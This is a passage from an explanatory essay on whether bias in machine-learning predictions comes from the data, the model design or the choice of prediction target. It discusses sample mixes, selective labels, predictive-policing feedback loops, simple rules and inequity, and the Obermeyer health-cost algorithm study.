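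For instance, suppose income affects repayment in the same way in two groups, but one group repays more often at every level of income. Examples from both groups help the learner estimate the effect of income, but only a group's own examples help it estimate that group's baseline repayment rate.

Take the simple case in which σ² = 1, p = 0.5, τ = 0 and δ = 0.05. A group with 9,000 examples has an error of about 0.061, and a group with 1,000 has an error of 0.082. Another 1,000 examples would reduce the smaller group's error to 0.072, but would hardly change the larger group's. Now suppose that the developers can afford 10,000 examples in total and that the minority is a tenth of the population:

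| Minority examples | Majority error | Minority error | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0605 | 0.0816 | 0.0626 |
| 1,877 | 0.0611 | 0.0731 | 0.0623 |
| 5,000 | 0.0641 | 0.0641 | 0.0641 |

The second row has the lowest average error, although it gives the minority almost twice its share of the population. This is because each additional example from a group reduces that group's error by less than the one before. Starting from the first row, one more minority example reduces the minority's error 27 times as much as one more majority example reduces the majority's. The minority has only a ninth of the majority's weight in the average, but its example still reduces the average error three times as much.

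In general, Rolf and colleagues show that each group's best share is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. Because the exponent is less than 1, the best shares are more equal than the groups' sizes. If σ² and p are the same for every group, any group of below-average size should therefore get at least its share of the population, and usually more. But if a minority's pattern is much easier to learn than the majority's, its best share may be smaller.

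This result differs from the lending example, in which the rule with the lowest average error served group B poorly, because the formula describes a model that can serve both groups well at once. Extra examples from one group then harm the other only by taking up places in the sample. The lender's model class required a choice between two rules, so the decisions suddenly became worse for A when B's share rose above one seventh. A formula in which error changes smoothly with the number of examples cannot represent this jump.

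### Reweighting compared with real data

If developers cannot collect more data from a group, they can give more weight to the examples they have. The usual method weights each example by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the training data. This gives the right estimate of the whole population's error on average, but it adds no information. If 100 people each count nine times, the estimate for their group typically varies three times as much from sample to sample as an estimate from 900 different people.

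Rolf and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets: photos of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online courses, and the Adult census data. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied each of two groups' share of it from zero to 100%. Over a wide middle range, the error for the whole population stayed fairly flat, while the errors for the individual groups could change considerably. Developers can therefore often reduce one group's error with little increase in the overall error. When a group's share was close to zero, though, the overall error could rise sharply.

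Reweighting did little for the course and census data, for which the researchers used random forests, and it made the predictions of book ratings worse. It helped more with the images, as did a method that trains the model to reduce error for the group with the highest error. But both methods helped most when one group was very rare, and they helped less than starting with a well-chosen mix of groups. Rolf and colleagues conclude that such methods are valuable partly because they make up for a poor sample.

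The fitted curves also give an idea of how many more examples it takes to halve the first term with real data. For the photos of animals and vehicles, p was close to the 0.5 in the example above, so it takes about four times as many. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.20, so it would take 32 times as many. These estimates are uncertain, and the exponents differed between groups, whereas the result about the best mix assumes they are the same.

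Using the formula to plan a sample is also risky. In one test, Rolf and colleagues used 2,500 reviews from each of two genres to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares. But for a training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the first sample.

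### Data from another place or period

A group may have many training examples that come from an unsuitable source. In the study by Rolf and colleagues, skin images came from several medical sources. One of these, SONIC, contained only benign lesions and supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. The researchers trained one model with the SONIC images and one without them, then tested both on images from the other sources. They measured how reliably each model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model trained with the SONIC images scored 0.890 and the one trained without them scored 0.905, so removing over 40% of the training data slightly improved the ranking.

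Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ in their audit because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on their own populations. In such cases, a developer could collect far more data at home without making the system much better abroad.

Data can also go out of date. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. It missed the 2009 pandemic and then predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed a change in Google's software, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. The model still counted these searches as signs of flu.

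### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether they would have repaid the loan, and a court that detains a defendant before trial doesn't find out whether they would have committed another crime in that time. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have a label, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

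The remaining records can be badly misleading. In the lending example, rule 1 approves 522 people in group A, of whom 36 default, and 28 in group B, of whom 4 default. The default rate among customers is 7% in A and 14% in B, even though applicants in the two groups were equally likely to repay. The lender refused 36 of the 60 people in B who would have repaid, but a manager who sees only the figures for customers may think it has been too generous to B. If the lender then trains a new model on its customers' records, B will make up 5% of the data instead of 10%.

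Audits have the same problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results in the whole population. One common test compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. If the auditor has repayment records only for approved applicants, that rate is 100% in every group, so there is never a gap between groups, whatever the lender does.

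Valdrighi and colleagues show that predicting the missing outcomes and using the predictions as labels can create a false gap between groups, because the same prediction error shifts the estimated repayment rate more in a group with more refusals. The lender refuses 42% of A and 72% of B. If its predictions for refused applicants are 10 percentage points too low in both groups, the estimated repayment rate will be 4.2 points too low in A and 7.2 in B. The groups will seem to differ by 3 points even though their true repayment rates are the same.

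D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If the model recommended refusing someone a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but there was no such record when the model recommended approving someone the officer had refused. Researchers can still work out the best and worst cases. If 15% of all applicants were refused by the officers but would be approved by the model, these people alone could make the model's error rate up to 15 points higher or lower than the officers'.

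To narrow this range, developers have to assume something about the refused applicants. They might assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. But the officer may have noticed something in the interview that is not in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same difficulty for judges, who may know more about a defendant than the algorithm does.

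De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the file contains everything the expert knew. If officers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no outcomes for those applicants to reweight. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose using the experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent. This works only if the experts are right, and a shared prejudice would also make them consistent.

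### Feedback loops

When an institution keeps retraining a model on the results of its own decisions, an early mistake can grow. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol.

Lum and Isaac compared 2010 police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use seemed fairly evenly spread, but arrests were about 200 times more frequent in two largely non-white and poor areas than in the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug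 use was roughly equal between the two groups.

So far this is only a biased sample. To test for a loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added these crimes to the records. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas. This loop does not depend on the survey estimates of where drug use takes place, which could be wrong. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, points out that even representative records would become unrepresentative once the software began to direct patrols.

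*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the process with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in area A or area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area its colour stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

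If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn never corrects its starting proportions. Two Oakland areas in the study had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If their true crime rates had been equal, the first would still have kept receiving about 62% of the patrols.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. When each area gets half the visits, B accounts for 52.4% of the new records, so its share of the visits rises. When B gets 80% of the visits, it accounts for 81.5% of the new records. B's share of new records is always above its share of visits, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

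That end may take a long time to reach. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and we ignore chance, B's share reaches 60% only after about 1,400 recorded crimes, which would take one officer more than 35 years. The loop runs faster when the crime rates differ more and when old records expire, as they do in PredPol's software. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with estimated drug-use rates from Oakland and a 1% chance each day that each record would disappear. The area with more crime ended up with all of the patrols in both of their comparisons, although it should have received 56.7% in one and 61.0% in the other.

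Their remedy is to discard some records. If officers spend 90% of their time in A, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Two areas with equal crime rates then contribute equal numbers of records. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions.

Lum and Isaac write that in cases like these "the problem resides with the data, not the algorithm". This is less clear in the urn model, where every recorded crime really happened and officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. The mistake is comparing the counts as if officers had visited both areas equally often, and the remedy corrects this without new data.

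Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. If the system uses only reported crimes, and the reports match the true crime rates, the loop disappears.

This may explain why the main field experiment found no sign of the problem. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the areas the algorithm picked, but these areas also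 had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, but not drug offences, which police mostly discover. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system that used arrests as its input. They also note that the result shows only that the algorithm did not change the ethnic make-up of arrests, not whether the arrests were fair to begin with. Because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, any distortion that built up in the records over several months could have affected both.

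Reported crimes are also a biased measure of crime. Lum and Isaac point out that people who distrust the police are less likely to call them, and that trust varies between neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports match the true crime rate and acknowledge that their correction may fail if that assumption is wrong.

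## The view that the model is the cause

LeCun's thought experiment kept the code fixed and changed the data. Supporters of the second view instead keep the data fixed, change the model's design, and check whether the same people still receive wrong decisions. If another design makes fewer mistakes about a group after training on the same data, the data alone cannot explain the first design's mistakes.

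### Hooker's argument

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, set out this view in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). In her examples, the problem usually starts with a group being rare in the data, and the model's design then affects how much worse the results are for that group.

Hooker argues that developers already accept that the model affects accuracy. Students of machine learning see that one curve can underfit the data and another overfit it, so they don't treat accuracy as purely a property of the data. The architecture, the training objective and the length of training all make some finished models more likely than others. The usual objectives prioritise average accuracy over everything else. Hooker compares this to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

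Hooker also has a practical reason for looking at the model. To repair a dataset by reweighting it, developers must know in advance which attributes matter and have reliable labels for those attributes and their proxies. They rarely have either for large collections of images, text or video. Datasets use different racial categories, and many people find questions about such attributes intrusive. Hooker therefore expects that changing the model will often be easier than collecting complete labels. Developers still need some labelled test cases to find out whether the change helped the group they were worried about.

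One of her examples is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much anyone can learn from the finished model about a single person's record. Each training example changes the model's weights, and developers cap the size of each change and then add random noise. Examples from a rare group tend to produce larger changes, because the model has not yet learned their pattern, so the cap reduces their effect more. The noise also does more damage to a pattern that only a few examples support. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell much more for underrepresented groups than for others. For example, a model trained this way to classify faces as male or female was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones.

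Later work disputes this. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that private models had gaps between groups similar to those of ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. On chest X-rays, the private models did not do systematically worse than the ordinary ones. If this holds generally, privacy harms rare groups mainly by making the whole model less accurate, and developers can reduce the harm by training a more accurate private model.

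Hooker also points to the length of training. Neural networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping early, perhaps to prevent overfitting, lowers accuracy on those examples in particular. Her own experiments found that compressing a finished model also harms rare groups most.

In all these cases, the harm depends on how rare the group is as well as on the model's design. The cases support Hooker's claim that a model can make a flaw in the data worse, but they do not show a model harming a group when the data is sound. LeCun could accept most of this, since his own list of causes includes the architecture and the training objective. Hooker disagrees with him more sharply about responsibility, arguing that people who call bias a data problem give model designers an excuse to leave it to someone else. *Bias in the Machine?* goes further and argues that technical repairs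 alone cannot make a system fair.

### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study what happens when an institution has flawless data but chooses a simpler rule. In their mathematical model, the institution knows the true value of every kind of applicant and has enough examples. Institutions choose simpler rules to avoid the cost of collecting more features, to prevent overfitting, or to have a rule that people can understand. Many also expect a simple rule to be fairer because outsiders can inspect it.

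The applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Their true value depends only on their features, so two people with the same features are equally good applicants whichever group they come from. The disadvantage is that valuable features are rarer in D. More exactly, if f(x) is the value of applicants with features x, and μ(x, A) and μ(x, D) are the shares of the population who have those features and belong to each group, then

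μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′)

This means that the higher the value, the fewer members of D there are for each member of A.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it receives the cell's average value as a score. At least one cell must contain people whose true values differ, since otherwise the rule would not simplify anything. Rules that drop a feature and small decision trees both have this form.

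The institution admits people in order of their scores until it runs out of places. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the result by its efficiency and its equity. They measure efficiency by the average true value of the people admitted, and equity by the share of those people who come from D rather than by an error gap.

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group D have the same test score, and a college can also read their essays. Applicants with strong essays have a true value of 1.0, and the others have a true value of 0.6. In group A, 80 applicants wrote strong essays, and in group D, 30 did, perhaps because the schools in D had fewer resources. If the college ignores the essays, all 200 applicants have the same estimated value, 0.82, and it has to draw lots. The table compares this lottery with three other rules for filling 110 places.

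| Rule | Average true value | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the essays and draw lots | 0.82 | 50% |
| Ignore the essays and rank A above D | 0.90 | 9% |
| Admit the 30 strong writers in D, then draw lots | 0.85 | 57% |
| Rank everyone by essay | 1.00 | 27% |

The first theorem is that for every simple rule, there is another that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity for any number of places, and better on both for some number. In the example, the college can admit the 30 strong writers in D first and then draw lots among the other 170 applicants. With 30 places, this raises the average value from 0.82 to 1.0 and D's share from 50% to 100%. The advantage shrinks as the number of places grows and disappears only when the college admits everyone.

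To prove the theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for a small change that improves both measures. If a cell contains both groups, it contains the same combinations of features for each, because a simple rule either specifies group membership or ignores it. The best applicants in the cell therefore include some from D, and the institution can move them into a separate, higher-ranked cell.

The proof is harder when every cell that mixes different values contains only one group. Then the disadvantage condition guarantees that some applicants in A score higher than applicants in D with the same features. The institution can move some D applicants up, some A applicants down, or both, depending on their true value. Sometimes it can move only a fraction of the people with a given set of features, so the better rule has to involve a lottery.

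The theorem guarantees that some more complex rule is better on both measures, but the most accurate rule can still be less equitable than the simple one. If the college ranks everyone by essay, it fills all 110 places with strong writers, but only 30 of them come from D, so D's share falls from 50% to 27%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example and acknowledge that it seems to support the intuition that simpler rules are fairer.

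The better rule in the example also treats equally good applicants differently, since the 80 strong writers in A must enter the draw. A college that had to ignore group membership, as the law sometimes requires, could not use this rule. It could use the essays only by moving strong writers in both groups ahead of the others, which would reduce D's share. So in this example, greater complexity helps D only if the college is willing and allowed to use group membership in D's favour.

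Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem shows how simplicity "transforms disadvantage into bias" by giving an institution an incentive to use group membership against the disadvantaged group. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more about an applicant's value from their group. If it ignores the essays, group membership becomes informative, because the average value is 0.92 in A and 0.72 in D. A college that cares only about efficiency would then rank all of A above all of D, and just 10 of the 110 places would go to D. The theorem applies to any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to people of different true values. Adding group membership to such a rule raises efficiency and lowers equity.

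In extreme cases, an institution would rather know an applicant's group than a relevant qualification. Suppose a job needs at least two of three qualifications. Each member of group A has a 90% chance of holding each one, each member of group D has a 10% chance, and the groups are the same size. An employer wants to hire half of the applicants but can check only one fact about each. If it hires those with the first qualification, 91% of them will be suitable. If it hires the members of A, 97% will be, even though group membership makes no difference once the employer knows all three qualifications.

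Kleinberg and Mullainathan also point to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race. This fits the second theorem, although the decision makers here were people and a law removed the information.

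The theorems require a stronger form of disadvantage than a lower average value in D. In one of the paper's examples, the average value is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. But D has the higher average both among applicants with the more important of two features (0.825 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.050 against 0.047), a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A simple rule that uses this feature and group membership then favours D, and no other rule improves on it in both respects. Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not know the weakest condition under which their theorems hold.

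The theorems also do not cover linear models, which add up points for each feature, because these models do not sort people into cells with accurate averages. Many credit scores are linear models. The theorems also assume that the institution knows every average exactly, so they do not cover the risk that a more complex rule would overfit a small sample.

### Underestimating rare outcomes

Other researchers have measured on data what happens when a learner simplifies too much. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, define a score for each group:

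underestimation score = share of the group for whom the model predicts the outcome / share who have it

A score below 1 means the model predicts the outcome for too few people in the group. The lender's rule 1 approved 522 people in group A, where 540 would have repaid, so its score for A is 0.97. In group B, it approved 28 people where 60 would have repaid, a score of 0.47.

The score compares totals, so it does not measure whether the model picked the right people. If a lender wrongly approves as many people as it wrongly refuses, its score is 1. A score of 1 also does not mean that groups receive equal treatment. If 30% of men and 11% of women in the data have high incomes, a model that predicts those shares scores 1 for both, although it predicts a high income for men almost three times as often.

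Cunningham and Delany used the Adult census data to compare a model that combines 5 decision trees with one that combines 50. About 11% of the women in the data earned over $50,000, but the smaller model predicted this for only 6%. The larger model underestimated the share by less. Overall accuracy was 85% for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one, so average error would hardly have revealed the problem. Because both models learned from the same records, the difference in their predictions comes from the model.

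Their second example shows why developers cannot avoid the problem just by allowing more complexity. They trained two decision trees to predict reoffending, one with 30 end points and another with 1,349. The large tree overfitted, so the small one was more accurate on new cases, though the small tree underestimated reoffending more, especially among white people, who made up about a third of the data. This error would have benefited white defendants, but underestimation harms a group when its members want the outcome being predicted.

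Cunningham and Delany then added an artificial group to two other datasets, one about wholesale customers and one about students' knowledge. The group made up 30% of the people without the favourable outcome and 15% of those with it. They trained seven common types of model with standard settings. The three that use decision trees did not underestimate the favourable outcome for the group, but the other four, including logistic regression and a neural network, did. This is evidence for the second view, because only the learning method changed. But Cunningham and Delany warn that tuning can greatly improve the four weaker methods and that regularised trees can also underestimate.

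They also varied the regularisation of the neural network. Strong regularisation made the model predict the favourable outcome too rarely for everyone. The group fared about the same as the whole population when it made up 30% of the cases with each outcome, but worse when it made up only 15% of those with the favourable outcome. Regularisation therefore caused the underestimation, and the imbalance in the data determined who was most affected.

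Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, name four causes of underestimation. The features may leave much of the outcome unexplained, regularisation may restrict the model, the outcome may be rare in the whole dataset, or the dataset may contain few members of the group. They argue that all four lead to underfitting. When the features are noisy, for instance, only a fairly simple model will work on new cases, and a simple model tends to predict the more common outcome.

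Despite the paper's title, only regularisation is clearly a choice about the model. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a group have the outcome, and the features don't help identify which 30. The most accurate prediction is "no" for all 100, so even an ideal predictor has an underestimation score of 0. A low score therefore does not prove that a better model exists. Developers would first have to separate noise from statistical bias, as the decomposition is meant to do.

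Blanzeisky and Cunningham tested the four causes by simulating 5,000 college applicants, half of them from a group that faced discrimination. Test scores depended on IQ and group membership, and applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, so the college admitted fewer people from this group. The researchers trained seven types of model on 70% of the applicants, tested them on the rest, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

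Adding random noise to the applicants' IQ and test scores made the models underestimate admissions from the group more. Stronger regularisation had the same effect in the four types of model that let developers control it directly. The researchers also varied the admission rates overall and within the group, and the underestimation was worst when both rates were very low.

They then tried to repair the problem by adding counterfactual examples, which are copies of real records with one fact changed. One method copies rejected applicants from the group and marks them as admitted. The other copies admitted applicants from the favoured group and changes their group membership. In the first tests, the researchers added enough copies to double the number of admitted applicants from the group. This often worked, but in extreme cases it greatly overcorrected. With the second method, the underestimation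 score ranged from 0.21 to 3.3 across the simulated datasets, and at 3.3 the model predicted over three times as many admissions as there really were.

The researchers therefore tuned the number of copies, trying amounts from 5% to 100% of the records available for copying and using held-out parts of the training data to choose the best. Both methods then brought the score close to 1 on one simulated dataset. The second method also raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, from 60.3% to 62.8%. A standard technique that creates new examples by interpolating between real ones did little on that dataset.

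All the methods reduced underestimation on the census and reoffending data, but none was best on both. The second method still overshot by about 10% on the census data.

These results don't fit neatly into either of the first two views. Blanzeisky and Cunningham blame the algorithm, but the repair that worked changed the data. Accounting for underestimation when choosing the model's settings, the more obvious remedy for a faulty model, gave an improvement of only 2%. A good score after the repair shows only that the totals match. Because the first method gives the learner false labels for real applicants, the model may predict the right number of admissions and still choose the wrong people.

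### Than's three theorems

In June 2026 Than published three theorems meant to show that some disparity is unavoidable. The first concerns the task, the second learning from a finite sample, and the third the model class. If the third shows what Than claims, it would give strong mathematical support to the view that the model is the cause.

All three compare the average cost of a rule for a group b with its average cost for everyone else. The cost can be any measure that is never negative, such as the error rate. Let p be the group's share of the population, C_b its cost, C_r the cost for the rest and C the overall cost. Than measures disparity by a ratio:

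ε = C_r / C_b

A ratio of 1 means parity. A ratio near 0 means group b is much worse off than everyone else, and a ratio above 1 means the others are worse off. Than prefers a ratio to a difference because error rates of 2% and 1% are much less equal than rates of 51% and 50%, although both pairs differ by one point.

The first theorem applies when even the best possible rule has some loss for group b, for example because its features are noisy. It gives a minimum overall loss for every value of the ratio. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to b, and the lowest possible error rate is 15% for b and zero for everyone else. The best rule has an overall error rate of 1.5%. A rule with equal error rates must be wrong about at least 15% of everyone, so parity requires ten times as many mistakes. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty with differences in noise, and no choice of model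 class removes it.

The second theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists and the labels contain no mistakes. It states that for any learner and any sample size, there is a population for which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. The formula replaces C_b with a small constant c whenever C_b is below c, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Than concludes that finite data makes disparity unavoidable even in ideal conditions.

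The bound does not support this conclusion. A ratio of 1 is above 1/4, so a learner that treats everyone equally satisfies the theorem. One such learner flips a coin for each person. Its error rate is one half in both groups, so the ratio is 1 as long as c is no more than one half. The bound excludes only average ratios below 1/4, where group b is much worse off than the rest. To show that disparity is unavoidable, Than would have to prove that the ratio stays away from 1.

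The proof does show that a learner's expected error rate outside group b is at least 1/4. Than divides the people outside b into at least twice as many equal parts as there are training examples and chooses each part's label by a coin toss. The training examples can fall in at most half of the parts, and in the rest the learner can only guess and is wrong half the time. Everyone in b has the same label, so b is the easier group to learn, whatever its size. A learner that got everyone in b right would leave a real gap, with an expected ratio of at least 5 if c is 0.05, but its errors would all fall on people outside b. The proof therefore does not support Than's explanation that small groups are harder to learn.

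Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples. The argument uses a lower bound on overall error that is proportional to c. Than lets c shrink slowly as the sample grows, so the bound does too. But c is part of the measure of fairness and does not restrict the learner. The same proof also gives a minimum overall error of (1 − p)/4 for any value of c. For every sample size, there is some population in which the error is at least that large, whether or not fairness is required.

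The third theorem is the one about model capacity. Let C_b* be the lowest cost for group b that any rule in the model class can achieve, and suppose it is above zero. Then every rule in the class satisfies

C ≥ ε · C_b* if ε is at most 1

C ≥ (1 − p) · ε · C_b* if ε is above 1

The proof starts with the overall cost, which is the weighted average of the two groups' costs, C = pC_b + (1 − p)C_r. Since C_r = εC_b, this equals C_b(p + (1 − p)ε). If ε is at most 1, the bracketed factor is at least ε. If ε is above 1, the factor is at least (1 − p)ε, since p is not negative. In both cases, C_b is at least C_b*, because no rule in the class does better for group b.

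Suppose the lender's model class contained only rules that use card history, and every one of them was wrong about at least 40% of group B. Rule 1 has an error rate of 10% in A and 40% in B, so the ratio is 0.25 and the theorem gives a minimum overall error of 10%. Its actual overall error is 13%. The lender could reach parity by approving everyone, since 40% of each group would default, but its overall error would then be 40%, the theorem's minimum for a ratio of 1. More records would not reduce C_b*, because it depends on the population and the rules in the class, not on the sample. To reduce it, the lender would have to enlarge the class, for example by adding the rent record.

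The theorem supports part of the second view. Without a larger model class, the lender can equalise the error rates only by making the results worse for everyone else. But the theorem assumes that the model class fails a group, and it gives developers no way to tell whether a real one does. Than also acknowledges that the size of these effects in practice is an open question.

The theorem also places almost no limit on rules under which group b does far worse than everyone else, because the minimum cost approaches 0 as the ratio does. The bound is this weak partly because the proof discards a term. Keeping it gives C ≥ C_b*(p + (1 − p)ε), which never falls below pC_b*. For rule 1, this stronger version gives exactly 13%. But it is still a limit on the overall cost, and that limit is low when the group is small.

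C_b* can be above zero because of noise alone. In that case, a larger model class would not help, and the third theorem describes the same problem as the first. In the original lending example, the class contained both rules, and its lowest error rate for group B was 10%, the same as with the combined model. The learner still chose rule 1 because no single rule in the class was best for both groups. Than's condition misses this kind of failure because it depends only on the best rule for each group separately.

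## The view that the prediction target is the cause

Collecting more examples and building a better model can both make predictions of the label more accurate, but that helps only if the label is worth predicting. Supporters of the third view argue that a flexible model trained on a large, representative sample can still treat people unjustly, because it may accurately predict the wrong target.

### Choosing what to predict

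*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is the classic account. The target is fairly easy to define for a spam filter, because people mostly agree about which messages are spam, but harder to define for an employer who wants "good" employees. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that there are usually many ways to define "good" and that reasonable people will disagree about them.

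Suppose an employer counts workers as good if they are rarely late. People with an immigrant background may be poorer on average and live further from work. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that this label puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. The company Evolv met a similar problem when it built a tool to predict which workers would soon quit. According to the testimony, one of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Evolv left distance out because it knew that distance could be closely related to race, as many neighbourhoods are segregated, but other companies kept it.

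The label may be perfectly accurate in these examples, but in others it records the target less accurately for some groups. Arrests, the proxy label in the parole example, give a racially biased picture of who commits crimes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* adds that tests are unlikely to reveal this bias, because the test cases usually have the same kind of label as the training cases.

A biased measure does less damage as a feature than as a label. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender or employer that treats days worked in the past three years as a sign of job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. If the label is sound, developers can discover the problem, because these women will do better than the model predicted. If the label has the same bias, the records will seem to confirm the predictions.

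### Health costs and health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outside researchers rarely know how a commercial system works, but this team had the tool's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as the patients' later medical records.

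The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

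To estimate how many places Black patients lost this way, the researchers simulated a different selection. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Black patients had more illness to begin with, an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. They made up about 12% of the sample, so an auditor who looked only at the original 17.7%, and not at illness, might have seen no problem, or even a bias in their favour.

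The explanation was the label the developers chose, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The software predicted this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap. Poorer patients may find it harder to travel to appointments or to take time away from work and children, and distrust of doctors or discrimination by them may also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

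### Why more patients or a larger model would not have helped

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then both cost $8,000, and a perfect cost predictor gives them the same score. Training on more patients or using a larger model could bring the predictions closer to $8,000, but accurate predictions would still rank the sicker patient no higher than the other. This would be true even if noise, statistical bias and variance were all zero in both groups.

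A more accurate model might even make the ranking worse. A crude model that used only the number of conditions would give equally ill patients the same score, because that number does not show whose care would cost less. A model with more capacity and more features, such as last year's visits to specialists, could identify the patients who tend to receive less care and lower their scores.

Changing the label, by contrast, had a large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

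| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the models differed by at most 4.4 percentage points on the usual measures of performance. The share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last.

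The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Like the experiments that changed only the data or only the model, this one changed a single component, and here the label accounts for most of the disparity.

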